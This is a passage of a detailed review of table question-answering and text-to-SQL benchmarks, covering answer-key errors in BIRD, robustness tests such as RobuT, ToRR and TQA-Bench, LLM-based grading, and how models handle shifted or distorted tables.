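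Hints can be wrong too. One equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. In Formula 1, "+1 Lap" means a driver finished one lap behind the leader, but some queries count these drivers as not having finished.

Realistic data thus makes a reliable answer key harder to write. Counting orders by country is simple when each country has one spelling, but annotators working with BIRD's databases also have to know what each code means and which rows to leave out. A second annotator doesn't help much if neither knows what "+1 Lap" means, because both will reach the same wrong result.

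The 52.8% figure isn't the share of wrong answers, though. Zhu and Choi describe two repaired versions of Mini-Dev. One leaves the questions and hints alone and changes 80 queries (16.1%), while the other repairs everything and changes 132 (26.5%). Even the lower share is more than twice the 7% of answers that reviewers corrected in FinQA, although the audits used different methods. Separately, *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the development set's 1,534 questions (about 27%). That audit kept the original query whenever a better one returned the same result, which may be one reason its figure is lower than 52.8%.

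Zhu and Choi, from the same research group as Jin, also checked about 2,500 training questions and found faults in 61.1%. One query computes the range of basketball players' body mass index from a table with some missing heights and weights, but the original version didn't exclude zero values, which it must do to give a sensible range. Such errors also affect what models learn. Training the open model Kimi-K2.6 on the original set lowered its Mini-Dev score, graded with the repaired answer key, by 7.0 points, while training it on the much smaller corrected set raised the score by 7.2.

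### How corrections reorder the systems

Jin and Zhu then took 100 random questions from the development set, corrected the 48 that had faults, and reran 16 text-to-SQL systems. Twelve scored higher and four scored lower.

| System | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62%, 7th place | 81%, joint 1st |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71%, 2nd place | 69%, 11th |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% |

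Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. Across all 16 systems, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

CHESS was often marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. In 12 cases, correcting only the key's query changed its answer from wrong to right, and 11 of its original queries already matched the corrected version. OpenSearch-SQL benefited from the errors. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter account of the same audit by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reports four questions where OpenSearch-SQL was marked correct because it counted duplicates, as the annotators had.

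With 100 questions, each one is worth a point, so systems with similar scores can swap places by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why one system gained 19 points and another lost 2. In November 2025, BIRD (2025) released a new development set with revised questions, hints and queries, so scores on the old and new sets aren't directly comparable.

### Scores in 2026

The best score on BIRD's public leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in 2026, according to a Thinking Machines blog post about training a text-to-SQL model. The company, whose training service Zhu and Choi used, reports scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Newer models have since replaced both. *BIRD-History* (2026) reports that the best systems score above 90% on Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark with much less data per database.

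Zhu and Choi compared systems on the two repaired versions of Mini-Dev:

| System | Only the answer key repaired | Questions and hints repaired too |
|---|---|---|
| SHARE, with GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| GenaSQL, with GPT-5.2 | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| OpenSearch-SQL, with GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6, trained on corrected questions | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| The same model, most common result of 16 tries | 93.0% | 94.2% |

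Repairing the questions and hints raised scores by between 1 and 5 points, even though the answer key was already correct for the questions as written. All these systems received the hints, so their scores don't measure how well they would work out the codes without them. The trained Kimi model could, however, run up to five rounds of queries to explore the data before answering.

Zhu and Choi call its 93.0% human-level because people scored 92.96% in 2023. The comparison is loose, because the people answered questions from the private test set, scored against its original key, while the model answered Mini-Dev questions, scored against a repaired key. The people were also BIRD's own annotators. Li and colleagues scored the annotators' first attempts at the test questions, then had them correct their queries with experts to produce the key. Any annotator's mistake that survived this process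 counted as a correct answer.

At this level, many of the remaining failures reflect disagreement about what the question means. Zhu and Choi read all of the trained model's failures on the two repaired sets and judged that in 69% of them, the model had chosen a valid reading that differed from the answer key's. In 60% of the genuine mistakes, the model left out a condition that the schema requires, such as excluding missing values.

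## RobuT, ToRR and TQA-Bench: the same questions with altered tables or grading

Correcting BIRD's answer key changed the ranking of the same systems. Other researchers have kept a benchmark's questions but changed how the tables look or how they grade the answers, which can also change scores a lot.

These changes test more than one ability. If somebody re-sorts the table of five orders or moves the country column to the left, four orders still come from the United States. A model that changes its answer is sensitive to presentation; it hasn't failed to clean the data, because the change introduced no error. But if somebody deletes the country of order 5, the count could be 3 or 4, and a good answer has to mention the missing value. Most of the experiments in this section changed only the presentation, but Wolff and Hulsebos also deleted values and duplicated rows.

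### RobuT: ten ways to alter an example

In *ROBUT*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had 15 graduate students alter examples from the development sets of WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA, on which Google had tested TAPAS. They made ten types of change, at four levels.

| Level | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Use a synonym | "Runner-up" becomes "second place" |
| Header | Abbreviate a column name | "Points" becomes "Pts" |
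| Content | Shuffle the rows | |
| Content | Shuffle the columns | |
| Content | Split a column | "Score" becomes "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score" |
| Content | Remove a column that another one implies | "Ranking" disappears but "Total Points" stays |
| Content | Add a related column | A table of soccer results gains a column for the crowd |
| Question | Reword a phrase | "How many" becomes "what is the quantity of" |
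| Question | Restructure the sentence | "When was" becomes "Please provide me with the date when" |
| Mixture | Combine changes from two or three levels | |

The paper gives a total of 143,477 pairs of original and altered examples. (Its detailed figures add up to 138,149, about 12,000 of which are unaltered questions.)

None of these changes gives a cell a new value. Zhao and colleagues left out edits to cell values because they might alter the answer and would take longer to check. RobuT therefore never changes "USA" to "U.S." in a cell, so it is a weak test of how models handle messy values.

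The WikiTableQuestions results show accuracy before and after each change. TableFormer is a version of TAPAS that depends much less on row and column order, while TAPEX reads the table as ordinary text. All these models are long out of date.

| Change | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header synonyms | 44.7% → 38.5% | 47.0% → 41.1% | 54.3% → 48.4% | 41.7% → 39.9% |
| Rows shuffled | 48.0% → 40.6% | 51.0% → 50.9% | 56.9% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 38.5% |
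| Columns shuffled | 45.7% → 42.5% | 51.2% → 51.0% | 54.4% → 48.5% | 40.9% → 40.0% |
| Columns split | 50.9% → 42.5% | 52.5% → 45.0% | 61.2% → 47.8% | 43.1% → 37.4% |
| Phrase reworded | 45.6% → 38.6% | 49.5% → 42.7% | 54.7% → 49.2% | 41.2% → 40.3% |
| Mixture | 44.5% → 32.0% | 47.6% → 35.3% | 52.0% → 39.5% | 37.4% → 30.6% |

Shuffling the rows probably lowered scores because of how people wrote the questions. Zhao and colleagues noticed that answers in WikiTableQuestions often come from the first three or last two rows, so a model trained on the dataset can learn to favour those rows. TableFormer's score barely fell when the rows were shuffled, but it fell about as much as TAPAS's when the headers were renamed.

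GPT-3 hadn't been trained on these datasets and generally lost the least accuracy. It was still less accurate than TAPEX after every change in the table, much like model B in the first section's example of misleading robustness scores. Each GPT-3 result comes from only 200 questions, so a drop of 0.9 points amounts to about two questions.

The drops for reworded questions are probably larger than ordinary rewording would cause, because the annotators could see the predictions of another table model, TaBERT, and had to look for wording that changed its answer.

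A drop in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed. TAPAS lost 7.4 points when the rows were reordered, which gives a robustness ratio of 85%, but only 74.8% of its correct answers stayed correct. About 12% of all questions went from right to wrong, and nearly 5% went from wrong to right.

Splitting columns lowered scores the most on WikiSQL, where TAPAS fell from 89.8% to 51.9% and GPT-3 from 80.2% to 55.5%. Part of the drop may come from the grading. If a question asks for the score of a match and the answer key still has "2–1" after the split, a model must join two cells to match it, but TAPAS can only return whole cells.

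Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 and a related model write altered examples. Training TAPAS on them raised its score on the mixture from 32.0% to 35.2%, but its score on the original questions fell from 48.3% to 46.5%.

### ToRR: 35 versions of each table

In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues tested 14 models on ten datasets covering six tasks. The datasets include FinQA, WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, and some require a written description of a table instead of an answer. They used 100 examples from most of the datasets.

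The researchers wrote each table in seven text formats. A row that reads `Sophia,26,F` in CSV, for instance, becomes `{"Name": "Sophia", "Age": "26", "Sex": "F"}` in JSON. In each format they either left the table unchanged or made one of four changes: reordering the rows, reordering the columns, turning rows into columns, or adding empty rows. That makes 7 × 5 = 35 versions with the same information.

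On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's scores with its best and worst formats on a dataset differed by only about 0.05 on average, and the four changes shifted overall scores by only about 0.03. No format was consistently best.

Scores on individual examples varied much more. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured robustness as 1 minus the average gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across the 35 versions of each example. The most robust model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 0.70, so its highest and lowest scores on an example differed by 0.30 on average. Average scores don't show this variation because a format that causes a mistake on one question may prevent a mistake on another.

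This measure is harsh, though, because on a question graded only as right or wrong, a model that fails on one version out of 35 has the same range as a model that fails on half of them.

The best overall score was 0.50, shared by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Six of the ten datasets use ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference text. A good answer in different words can score low, so 0.50 doesn't mean the models got half the questions wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.92 on WikiTableQuestions and 0.86 on TabFact, but only 0.43 on FinQA, where the researchers used program accuracy, a stricter metric.

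Format has a larger effect on rankings. The researchers ranked the models using one randomly chosen version, repeated this 30 times, and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For FinQA, W was 0.35 when each ranking used one version and 0.93 when it used 11. For NumericNLG, which asks for descriptions of scientific tables, W rose only from 0.29 to 0.54. Some of the disagreement must come from models with nearly equal scores, which can swap places after a tiny change. Even so, a benchmark that uses a single format is weak evidence that one model is slightly better than another.

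Testing each question in more versions is an easy way to make rankings more consistent when questions are scarce. Rankings from 50 examples in two versions each were about as consistent as rankings from 100 examples in one version.

The format of a table may affect small models' scores more. *TQA-Bench* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about several related tables. On the shortest tables, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.6% with Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars, and 34.3% with JSON. Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.9% with Markdown and 41.0% with JSON.

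### Searching for the worst order

Random shuffling shows how a model copes with a typical new order. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, looked for the most damaging one. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible orders (8! × 8!), too many to try, so they used a search that works much like training in reverse:

1. Start with a "soft" order, in which a row can be, say, 70% in second place and 30% in fifth. Do the same for the columns.
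2. Calculate how a small change in these percentages would affect the model's probability of giving the right answer, and adjust them to make that answer less likely.
3. Penalise in-between percentages, so that each one moves towards 0 or 100.
4. After 20 rounds, choose the real order closest to the result.

The header row always stays on top. The search takes about ten seconds per question on one processor, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations. For closed models, Dong and colleagues tried random orders and repeatedly recombined the most damaging ones.

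They first removed the 3% of WikiTableQuestions questions that depend on the order, such as those about the last row. Gemini 2.5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1 against the answer key.

| Model, on WikiTableQuestions | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
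| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

In one example, the question is which Australian sports competition had the largest average match attendance. The answer is the State of Origin series, with 62,202. Llama answered correctly from the original table. After the search rearranged the table, Llama started copying it out, garbled several names and numbers, and ended with "62".

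The search results describe a worst case, and Dong and colleagues present them as a diagnostic, not an estimate of everyday performance. The random orders are more informative about everyday performance, and they also suggest that the failures are concentrated in certain questions. If a new order gave every question the same 22% chance of failure, GPT-4o would answer almost no questions correctly in all 20 orders. It still scored 0.65, so it seems to answer most questions correctly in almost any order.

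Moving columns usually lowered scores more than moving rows. Reversing the rows lowered GPT-4o's score to 0.91, while reversing the columns lowered it to 0.82. This may be because moving columns changes the text of every row, while moving rows changes only their order.

GPT-4o lost 0.17 from one random order, whereas reordering had little effect on average in ToRR. This may be partly because Dong and colleagues moved rows and columns together, which did more damage than moving either alone, and because ToRR's average includes writing tasks. The effect also depends heavily on the dataset. GPT-4o lost only 0.04 on FeTaQA, which asks for answers in full sentences, but 0.28 on TAT-QA, which uses financial reports. Some of the TAT-QA loss may come from changes to the tables' meaning rather than a weakness in the model. Order can carry meaning in a financial table, for example when one heading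 covers several neighbouring columns, and a filter based on the wording of the questions would miss that.

A correct database query that names its columns gives the same count or total however the table is ordered. But such queries can fail when the columns change, as Zhang and colleagues found when they merged columns into written sentences. Weaver, which combines SQL with a language model, scored highest on those rewritten tables, at 57.7%.

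### TQA-Bench without the answer options

TQA-Bench takes its tables from BIRD, the World Bank and the US government's open-data site. Qiu and colleagues cut large databases down to samples that a model could read, then generated questions from templates and computed the answers with code. They used multiple choice because it makes grading unambiguous, though they acknowledge that it can hide some of the difficulty of producing an answer.

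Each question has four options, and for numerical questions the three wrong ones are the right answer multiplied by 0.25, 2 and 3. If the average delay of a group of flights is 12 minutes, the options are 3, 12, 24 and 36, so a model that roughly estimates 10 minutes can pick the right one. A model could even ignore the table, because the right answer is always the second-smallest option when the numbers are positive. For correlations, which can't exceed 1, some wrong options may be impossible, such as 1.2 and 1.8 when the answer is 0.6.

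Wolff and Hulsebos removed the answer options and let models answer freely. The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B on the tables that both studies label "8K".

| Question type | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a column | 50.0% | 8.1% |
| Difference between columns | 59.0% | 6.0% |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If the model worked out some answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, it would have to work out about 33% of the averages and 45% of the differences to get the scores in the middle column. Being able to choose the nearest option probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

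The comparison isn't exact. Wolff and Hulsebos had reworded some questions, and the tables may have differed in size, since TQA-Bench's "8K" tables take up 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Size can't explain much, because Qwen scored only 11.3% and 7.2% on their "4K" tables. Their prompt also kept the instruction to "evaluate each option", although there were no options. That may have confused small models, but Wolff and Hulsebos tried other prompts and saw no significant difference.

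TQA-Bench also shows how much preprocessing can help. Its questions require a model to connect several tables, such as one of flights and another of airports. When Qiu and colleagues merged the necessary tables beforehand, Qwen2.5 7B's score on an airline database rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 48.4% to 54.5%. Merging took some care because, for example, two tables each had a column called "Description", and the merged table needed a distinct name for each.

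### Grading free answers

When a question has no multiple-choice options, a grader has to decide whether a long answer matches a short reference answer. Wolff and Hulsebos first tested two common measures of text similarity. SacreBLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore compares their meanings using representations from a language model.

They needed some answers they knew were right and some they knew were wrong. For 175 lookup questions, they gave a model the table row containing the answer. For another 175, they first replaced the answer in the row with another value from the same column, so that the model would give a realistic wrong answer. A human check showed that about 94% of the intended right answers were right and 98% of the intended wrong answers were wrong.

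Neither measure could separate the two groups. In a similar example from another dataset, the correct answer to a question about the population of Dawson City, Canada, is 1,375. A sentence with that number had a BERTScore of 0.83, and a sentence with 45,000 had 0.81. The number is a small part of a long sentence, so changing it hardly affects the score. In the sports example from Dong and colleagues, Llama's garbled answer scored a perfect 1.0 on a version of ROUGE because the copied table happened to contain the words "State of Origin series".

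Wolff and Hulsebos then used a language model, Qwen2.5 32B, as a judge. They gave it the question, the answer to be graded and the answer key, but not the table. It accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 99.2% of the incorrect ones.

Given these error rates, a model with true accuracy *p* should score 0.958*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) on average. A true accuracy of 10% becomes 10.3%, so judging errors of this size can't explain Qwen's low scores when it isn't given the options. They would matter more for a very good model, because even a perfect one would score only 95.8%. The judge was tested only on lookups, so it might be less accurate on averages and correlations, where it has to decide how much rounding to allow.

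Other studies found similar agreement between model judges and people. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with a person on 96 of 100 cases. In *SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific tables, a Llama judge agreed with people on 97.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.5% of a smaller model's.

A judge can still make basic mistakes. *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark about real estate, describes a judge that rejected correct lists because the items were in reverse order and accepted lists as answers to "how many" questions. The judge's total scores differed from exact-match scores by at most 0.3 points, so the two kinds of mistake may have largely cancelled out. *ReCoQA* recommends exact match, whereas *SciTaRC* rejects it as a main measure because it penalises extra words and minor differences in format. They differ partly because *SciTaRC*'s answers often combine several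 pieces of text and numbers.

*TableVista* (2026) combines the two methods by accepting exact matches immediately and sending only the other answers to a judge, which is instructed not to accept 20 when the correct answer is 2. The exact-match step keeps the judge from rejecting correct answers in the expected format, but the judge can still accept a wrong answer.

### Missing values, duplicates and shuffled columns

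Wolff and Hulsebos used their judge to measure how three changes to the tables affected accuracy. They deleted a value needed for the answer, copied some rows to other places in the same table, or shuffled the columns. The results table gives accuracy before and after each change for two small models, both now old. The missing-value tests used larger tables, so accuracy was lower even before the change.

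| Change | Question type | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Sum | 16% → 8% | 13% → 16% |
| Missing value | Average | 17% → 11% | 11% → 19% |
| Duplicate rows | Sum | 41% → 20% | 30% → 31% |
| Duplicate rows | Average | 36% → 17% | 36% → 20% |
| Shuffled columns | Sum | 41% → 30% | 30% → 28% |
| Shuffled columns | Average | 36% → 28% | 36% → 32% |

The results for missing values are hard to interpret, partly because the answer key treats a missing value as 0. For delays of 10 minutes, 20 minutes and a blank, the average in the key would be 10 minutes. SQL would skip the blank and return 15, and a model that did the same would be marked wrong. For sums, skipping the blank and counting it as 0 give the same result.

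Qwen's score on simple lookups rose from 29% to 43% when the value was missing. Wolff and Hulsebos suggest that the model declined to answer and the judge accepted this, which is reasonable when there is nothing to find. But a model that often fails to find values would also score higher when they are missing, even if it couldn't tell a blank cell from one it had overlooked.

They therefore also recorded whether the models mentioned the problem. Both models mentioned missing values in 44% of answers about sums and 51% about averages. They mentioned duplicates less often, Llama in 27% of answers about sums and 11% about averages, and Qwen in 8% and 6%. The answer key treats repeated rows as errors, but the prompt didn't tell the models this, and in some tables two identical rows could record two real events.

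Changing the column order had a smaller effect overall, although Llama lost 11 of its 41 points on sums. Only this loss is due purely to presentation, since the shuffled table contains the same data.

Stronger models have largely overcome the arithmetic problems that kept these scores low. On the multiple-choice version of TQA-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored between 95.9% and 97.4% at all four table sizes. GPT-5.1 scored 87.3% on the smallest tables and 74.4% on the largest, and letting it run code raised these scores only to 87.5% and 77.5%. These tests used the original tables and kept the answer options, so they don't measure whether either model would notice a missing value or a duplicate row.

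## Distorted Wikipedia tables: can models repair a broken layout?

Re-sorting a table, as RobuT and ToRR did, leaves it correct. But copying a table out of a PDF or scraping it from a website can introduce errors, such as a column shifted up one row or a 5 turned into an S. A careful reader often notices these errors and corrects them before answering. Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether language models do the same.

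The study calls these faults distortions, meaning errors that leave enough information to recover the original table. A program made 506 distorted items from 316 WikiTableQuestions tables, and a language model and then human reviewers checked the results. Each item keeps its original question and answer, so a model that repairs the table can still answer correctly. The first version of the study, from January 2026, was a pilot with 50 hand-made items, some about business records.

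### Nine kinds of distortion

In the larger set, 241 items have semantic distortions, which change what an entry or label appears to mean. The other 265 have structural distortions, which mostly put entries in the wrong place.

| Distortion | Group | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Character swap | Semantic | 152 becomes 1S2 |
| Stray character | Semantic | 235 becomes 2'35 |
| Swapped decimal separators | Semantic | 2,345.65 becomes 2.345,65 |
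| Wrong label | Semantic | The headings "Gold" and "Total" trade places |
| Vertical shift | Structural | A column of populations moves up one row |
| Horizontal shift | Structural | One order's entries all move a column to the right |
| Merged cells | Structural | "Oslo" and "Norway" become "Oslo Norway" in one cell |
| Split cell | Structural | "New York" becomes "New" and "York" in two cells |
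| Footnote mark | Structural | 14 becomes 14* |

The wrong-label example comes from a medal table in the pilot, and the question is which country won the most medals. The Netherlands has 20 under "Total", 8 under "Silver", 0 under "Bronze" and 28 under "Gold". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, and 20 + 8 + 0 = 28, so the "Total" and "Gold" headings must be swapped. A model that uses the column headed "Total" picks the Netherlands, but the correct answer is Italy, with 29 medals.

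Some distortions don't affect the answer. Another pilot item swaps the labels for weight and volume in a table of shipments. The question is which three destinations received the most weight, and the answer is Singapore, Sydney and London. In the 25 shipments the paper prints, adding up the volumes by mistake gives the same three cities in the same order. A model could therefore answer correctly without detecting the swap.

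### A column one row too high

Vertical shifts are harder to spot. One pilot table lists Wisconsin cities with their populations in 2000 and 2010, and the whole 2010 column has moved up one row. Each city now has the 2010 population of the next city in the alphabet. The question asks for the three cities with the most population growth. These ten rows include both the right answer and the wrong one:

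| City | 2000 | 2010, as shifted | Apparent growth | 2010, repaired | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigo | 8,560 | 72,623 | 64,063 | 8,234 | −326 |
| Appleton | 70,087 | 2,925 | −67,162 | 72,623 | 2,536 |
| Arcadia | 2,402 | 8,216 | 5,814 | 2,925 | 523 |
| Ashland | 8,620 | 1,550 | −7,070 | 8,216 | −404 |
| Augusta | 1,460 | 12,048 | 10,588 | 1,550 | 90 |
| Baraboo | 10,711 | 3,423 | −7,288 | 12,048 | 1,337 |
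| Barron | 3,248 | 487 | −2,761 | 3,423 | 175 |
| Bayfield | 611 | 16,243 | 15,632 | 487 | −124 |
| Beaver Dam | 15,169 | 36,966 | 21,797 | 16,243 | 1,074 |
| Beloit | 35,775 | 5,524 | −30,251 | 36,966 | 1,191 |

A program that subtracts one population from the other in each row returns Antigo, Beaver Dam and Bayfield, but the correct answer is Appleton, Baraboo and Beloit. The method is sensible, and the program runs without error because every entry is a valid population. The result is absurd, though, because Antigo would have grown more than eightfold in ten years while Appleton lost 96% of its people. The ends of the column also offer clues, since one population sits among the headings and the last city has none.

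Even with the table repaired, the answer depends on how "growth" is measured. Arcadia grew fastest in percentage terms, by 22%, so the answer key is correct only if "growth" means the number of people added.

Shifts like this happen in practice and can do harm. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) re-examined 45 genes that Hsu and colleagues had published as a guide to which tumours respond to cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. The activity of the listed genes didn't separate sensitive cells from resistant ones, but the activity of the genes one row down in the data separated them clearly. Rerunning the original software reproduced 41 of the 45 genes, each one row away from the gene on the published list. A clinical trial was already using the cisplatin predictor to choose patients' treatment. In Baggerly and Coombes's experience, row and column offsets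 are among the most common errors in this kind of work.

They needed the original measurements to find the shift, because a list of gene names doesn't show that every name is off by one. The Wisconsin table, by contrast, contains everything needed to repair it. Dutta and colleagues chose only recoverable faults, so their scores don't cover shifts that nobody could detect from the table alone.

### How far accuracy fell

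Dutta and colleagues supplied each table as text, as an image, or only as an uploaded file. In some setups the models could also run Python. The last column gives accuracy when the prompt warned the model that the table might contain errors.

| Model | Input | Intact tables | Distorted tables | Distorted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableLLM-7B | Text and code | 34.79% | 7.76% | 7.25% |
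| TableGPT2-7B | Text and code | 46.96% | 10.84% | 14.69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Text and code | 53.66% | 21.98% | 22.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Text | 74.70% | 55.25% | 55.95% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 81.42% | 60.87% | 64.23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text and code | 83.99% | 65.02% | 74.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Image | 85.94% | 63.13% | 68.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 87.98% | 72.46% | 76.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text and code | 87.55% | 78.85% | 84.46% |

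TableLLM and TableGPT2, the two models trained specifically on tables, did worst, losing more than three quarters of their accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Opus did much better, and their developers have since released stronger models.

According to the paper's abstract, even frontier models reach only 68% on distorted tables, while its text gives a top score of 78.85%. The lower figure matches the average of all ten unwarned setups for GPT-5.4 and Opus (67.96%), and the higher one is the best single setup. The average includes some setups that a user could easily avoid, such as giving the model an image and no way to run code. It also hides a gap of about 10 points between GPT-5.4 (62.9%) and Opus (73.0%).

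Neither figure measures how much the distortions lowered accuracy, because no setup reached 90% even on the intact tables. The ten setups averaged about 84% on the intact tables, so the average loss was about 16 points. Opus's best setup got 21% of the distorted items wrong, but it also got 12% of the intact ones wrong. Some of those failures probably have nothing to do with reading tables, because WikiTableQuestions has errors in its answer key and the study used exact match. Opus's loss of 8.7 points is still too large to dismiss as chance, since a sample of 506 items has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

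Memorised answers could make the loss look smaller than it is. *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* raises this concern about tests that use WikiTableQuestions, which has been public since 2015. Distorting a table doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that had memorised that answer could give it without repairing the layout. General knowledge from training can also provide a clue to Appleton's population, but not to the figures in a company's private sales records.

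### Dropped rows and vertical shifts

Dutta and colleagues observed that models often discarded inconsistent entries instead of repairing them. In a pilot table of 24 sales orders, the values in four orders have shifted to the right, so the quantity column contains the word "Grocery" and the real quantity is under the unit price. The question is which product sold the most units, and a model that discards those four orders could get it wrong.

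All four shifted orders are for coffee beans. A program that converts the quantities to numbers and skips any it can't convert counts 11 units of coffee beans and 22 office chairs, so it returns "office chairs". The four skipped orders contain another 18 units, which bring coffee beans to 29 and make them the right answer. Skipping text that isn't a number is a common way to clean data, and it worked well for the "tba" in the GameStorm attendance table, but here it removes real sales.

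The word "Grocery" in a column of numbers is an obvious sign of a horizontal shift. A vertical shift usually leaves numbers under numbers and dates under dates, so a model has to compare columns to notice it. In the pilot, GPT-5.2 answered all 12 items with horizontal shifts correctly from text, but only 3 of the 11 with vertical shifts. GPT-5 with a warning had the best result on vertical shifts, 5 out of 11.

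The larger study also found vertical shifts especially hard. Its text reports that even the best configuration, Opus with text and code, scored only 57.38% on them. That configuration was the best overall, but the detailed results show that Opus did better on vertical shifts with an image and code (63.93%) and with only the uploaded file and code (70.49%). These percentages fit 35, 39 and 43 correct answers out of 61, differences small enough that the uploaded file may not really be the better input. Even 70.49% is well below the 78.87% that Opus, when warned, scored on all structural distortions with the same input.

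### What a warning changes

In the pilot, the warning was one extra instruction for the model to correct any inconsistencies, such as shifted rows and columns, before its analysis.

One pilot question shows how the warning changed GPT-5's code. The task was to count the employees who worked overtime, using a timesheet in which two rows had moved one column to the right, putting ordinary working hours under "OvertimeHours". Without the warning, GPT-5 wrote a program that counted every employee with a positive number in that column. In the 20 rows printed in the paper, this gives 10 employees instead of 8. With the warning, its program looked for rows with a blank entry number and an entry code in the date column, and moved them back to the left before counting.

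In the main study, the warning recovered 5.6 of the 8.7 points that Opus had lost with text and code, and 9.1 of GPT-5.4's 19.0 points. An instruction this short can't teach a model to repair tables, so both models must already have been able to make many of these repairs but treated the table as correct by default. The gain was larger in one pilot case, where GPT-5.1 with text and code answered 1 of the 12 horizontal-shift items correctly without the warning and 9 with it.

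The errors that remain after the warning may occur because the models cannot make the repairs, or because they need more specific instructions. The warning explicitly mentioned shifted columns, yet GPT-5.1 solved only 2 of the 11 vertical-shift items, so a lack of ability seems more likely for that distortion. The warning barely helped the small models, except TableGPT2, which gained about 4 points.

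The warning helped more when models could run code. Across GPT-5.4 and Opus, it raised accuracy by an average of about 8 points in the six setups with code and 3.5 points in the four without. A model that finds a shifted column can realign it exactly with a line of Python, but without code it has to keep track of the corrected positions while it reasons.

*Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) turned WikiTableQuestions tables on their side, so that the headings ran down the first column. Such a table is valid, but most table software expects the headings in the top row. Turning the tables lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.50% to 51.14% when it read them as text, and from 55.91% to 12.45% when it used Python.

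Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 about the layout directly. It recognised only 32.54% of the sideways tables as needing to be turned. But when they gave it the first row and the first column and asked which contained the headings, it chose correctly for 94.77% of the same tables. GPT-3.5 could evidently identify headings, but whether it did so depended on how they worded the question. It also had trouble fixing the layout, turning only about half of the tables correctly when it had to write them out itself.

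Warnings may also do harm, because a model that expects errors could "repair" a table that was fine, such as one showing a city that really did shrink. Dutta and colleagues report only one score for intact tables in each setup, so their results don't show whether the warning lowers it. In TabularMath, models warned about possible flaws did worse on sound problems. Liu and colleagues' two-step method, which transposes a table if necessary and then sorts its rows, lowered GPT-3.5's score on the original tables by less than a point.

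The single score for intact tables also makes the robustness ratios slightly unreliable. With the warning, text and code, Opus scored 90.46% on semantic distortions, higher than its 87.55% on intact tables. This may be because the warning made Opus more careful in general, or because the tables with semantic distortions had easier questions to begin with.

### Training on distorted tables

Dutta and colleagues also tried to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-4B, to check tables routinely. They used a mixture of intact and distorted tables, and each training example showed how to inspect the table, repair any faults and then answer the question. They included the intact tables so that the models wouldn't learn to assume that every table is broken.

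Both models improved on distorted tables after training, Qwen from 18.48% to 23.26% and Gemma from 30.43% to 39.13%. Yet Gemma's robustness ratio fell, as the first section noted, because it improved more on intact tables. The percentages imply a test set of 92 questions. Before training, Gemma answered 30 correctly with intact tables and 28 with distorted ones, a ratio of 93%. After training, it averaged about 51 with intact tables and 36 with distorted ones, a ratio of 70%.

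Before training, Gemma failed two thirds of the questions even on intact tables, so distortions could not lower its score much further. Training seems to have taught it mainly how to answer questions about tables. Measuring how much it learned about repair would require comparing it with a copy trained only on intact tables.

The results by type are also mixed. The scores after training are averages over several runs, so they aren't whole numbers.

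| Distortion | Test items | Gemma correct before | Gemma correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character swap | 29 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Swapped decimal separators | 16 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Horizontal shift | 11 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Merged cells | 11 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Wrong label | 9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Vertical shift | 6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Split cell | 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Stray character | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Footnote mark | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports a 45-point gain on tables with stray characters, but this amounts to fewer than two questions. The improvement on horizontal shifts is better evidence that Gemma learned to make some repairs. Gemma got worse on vertical shifts, although six items are too few to conclude much.

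### Newer models, and tables that nobody can repair

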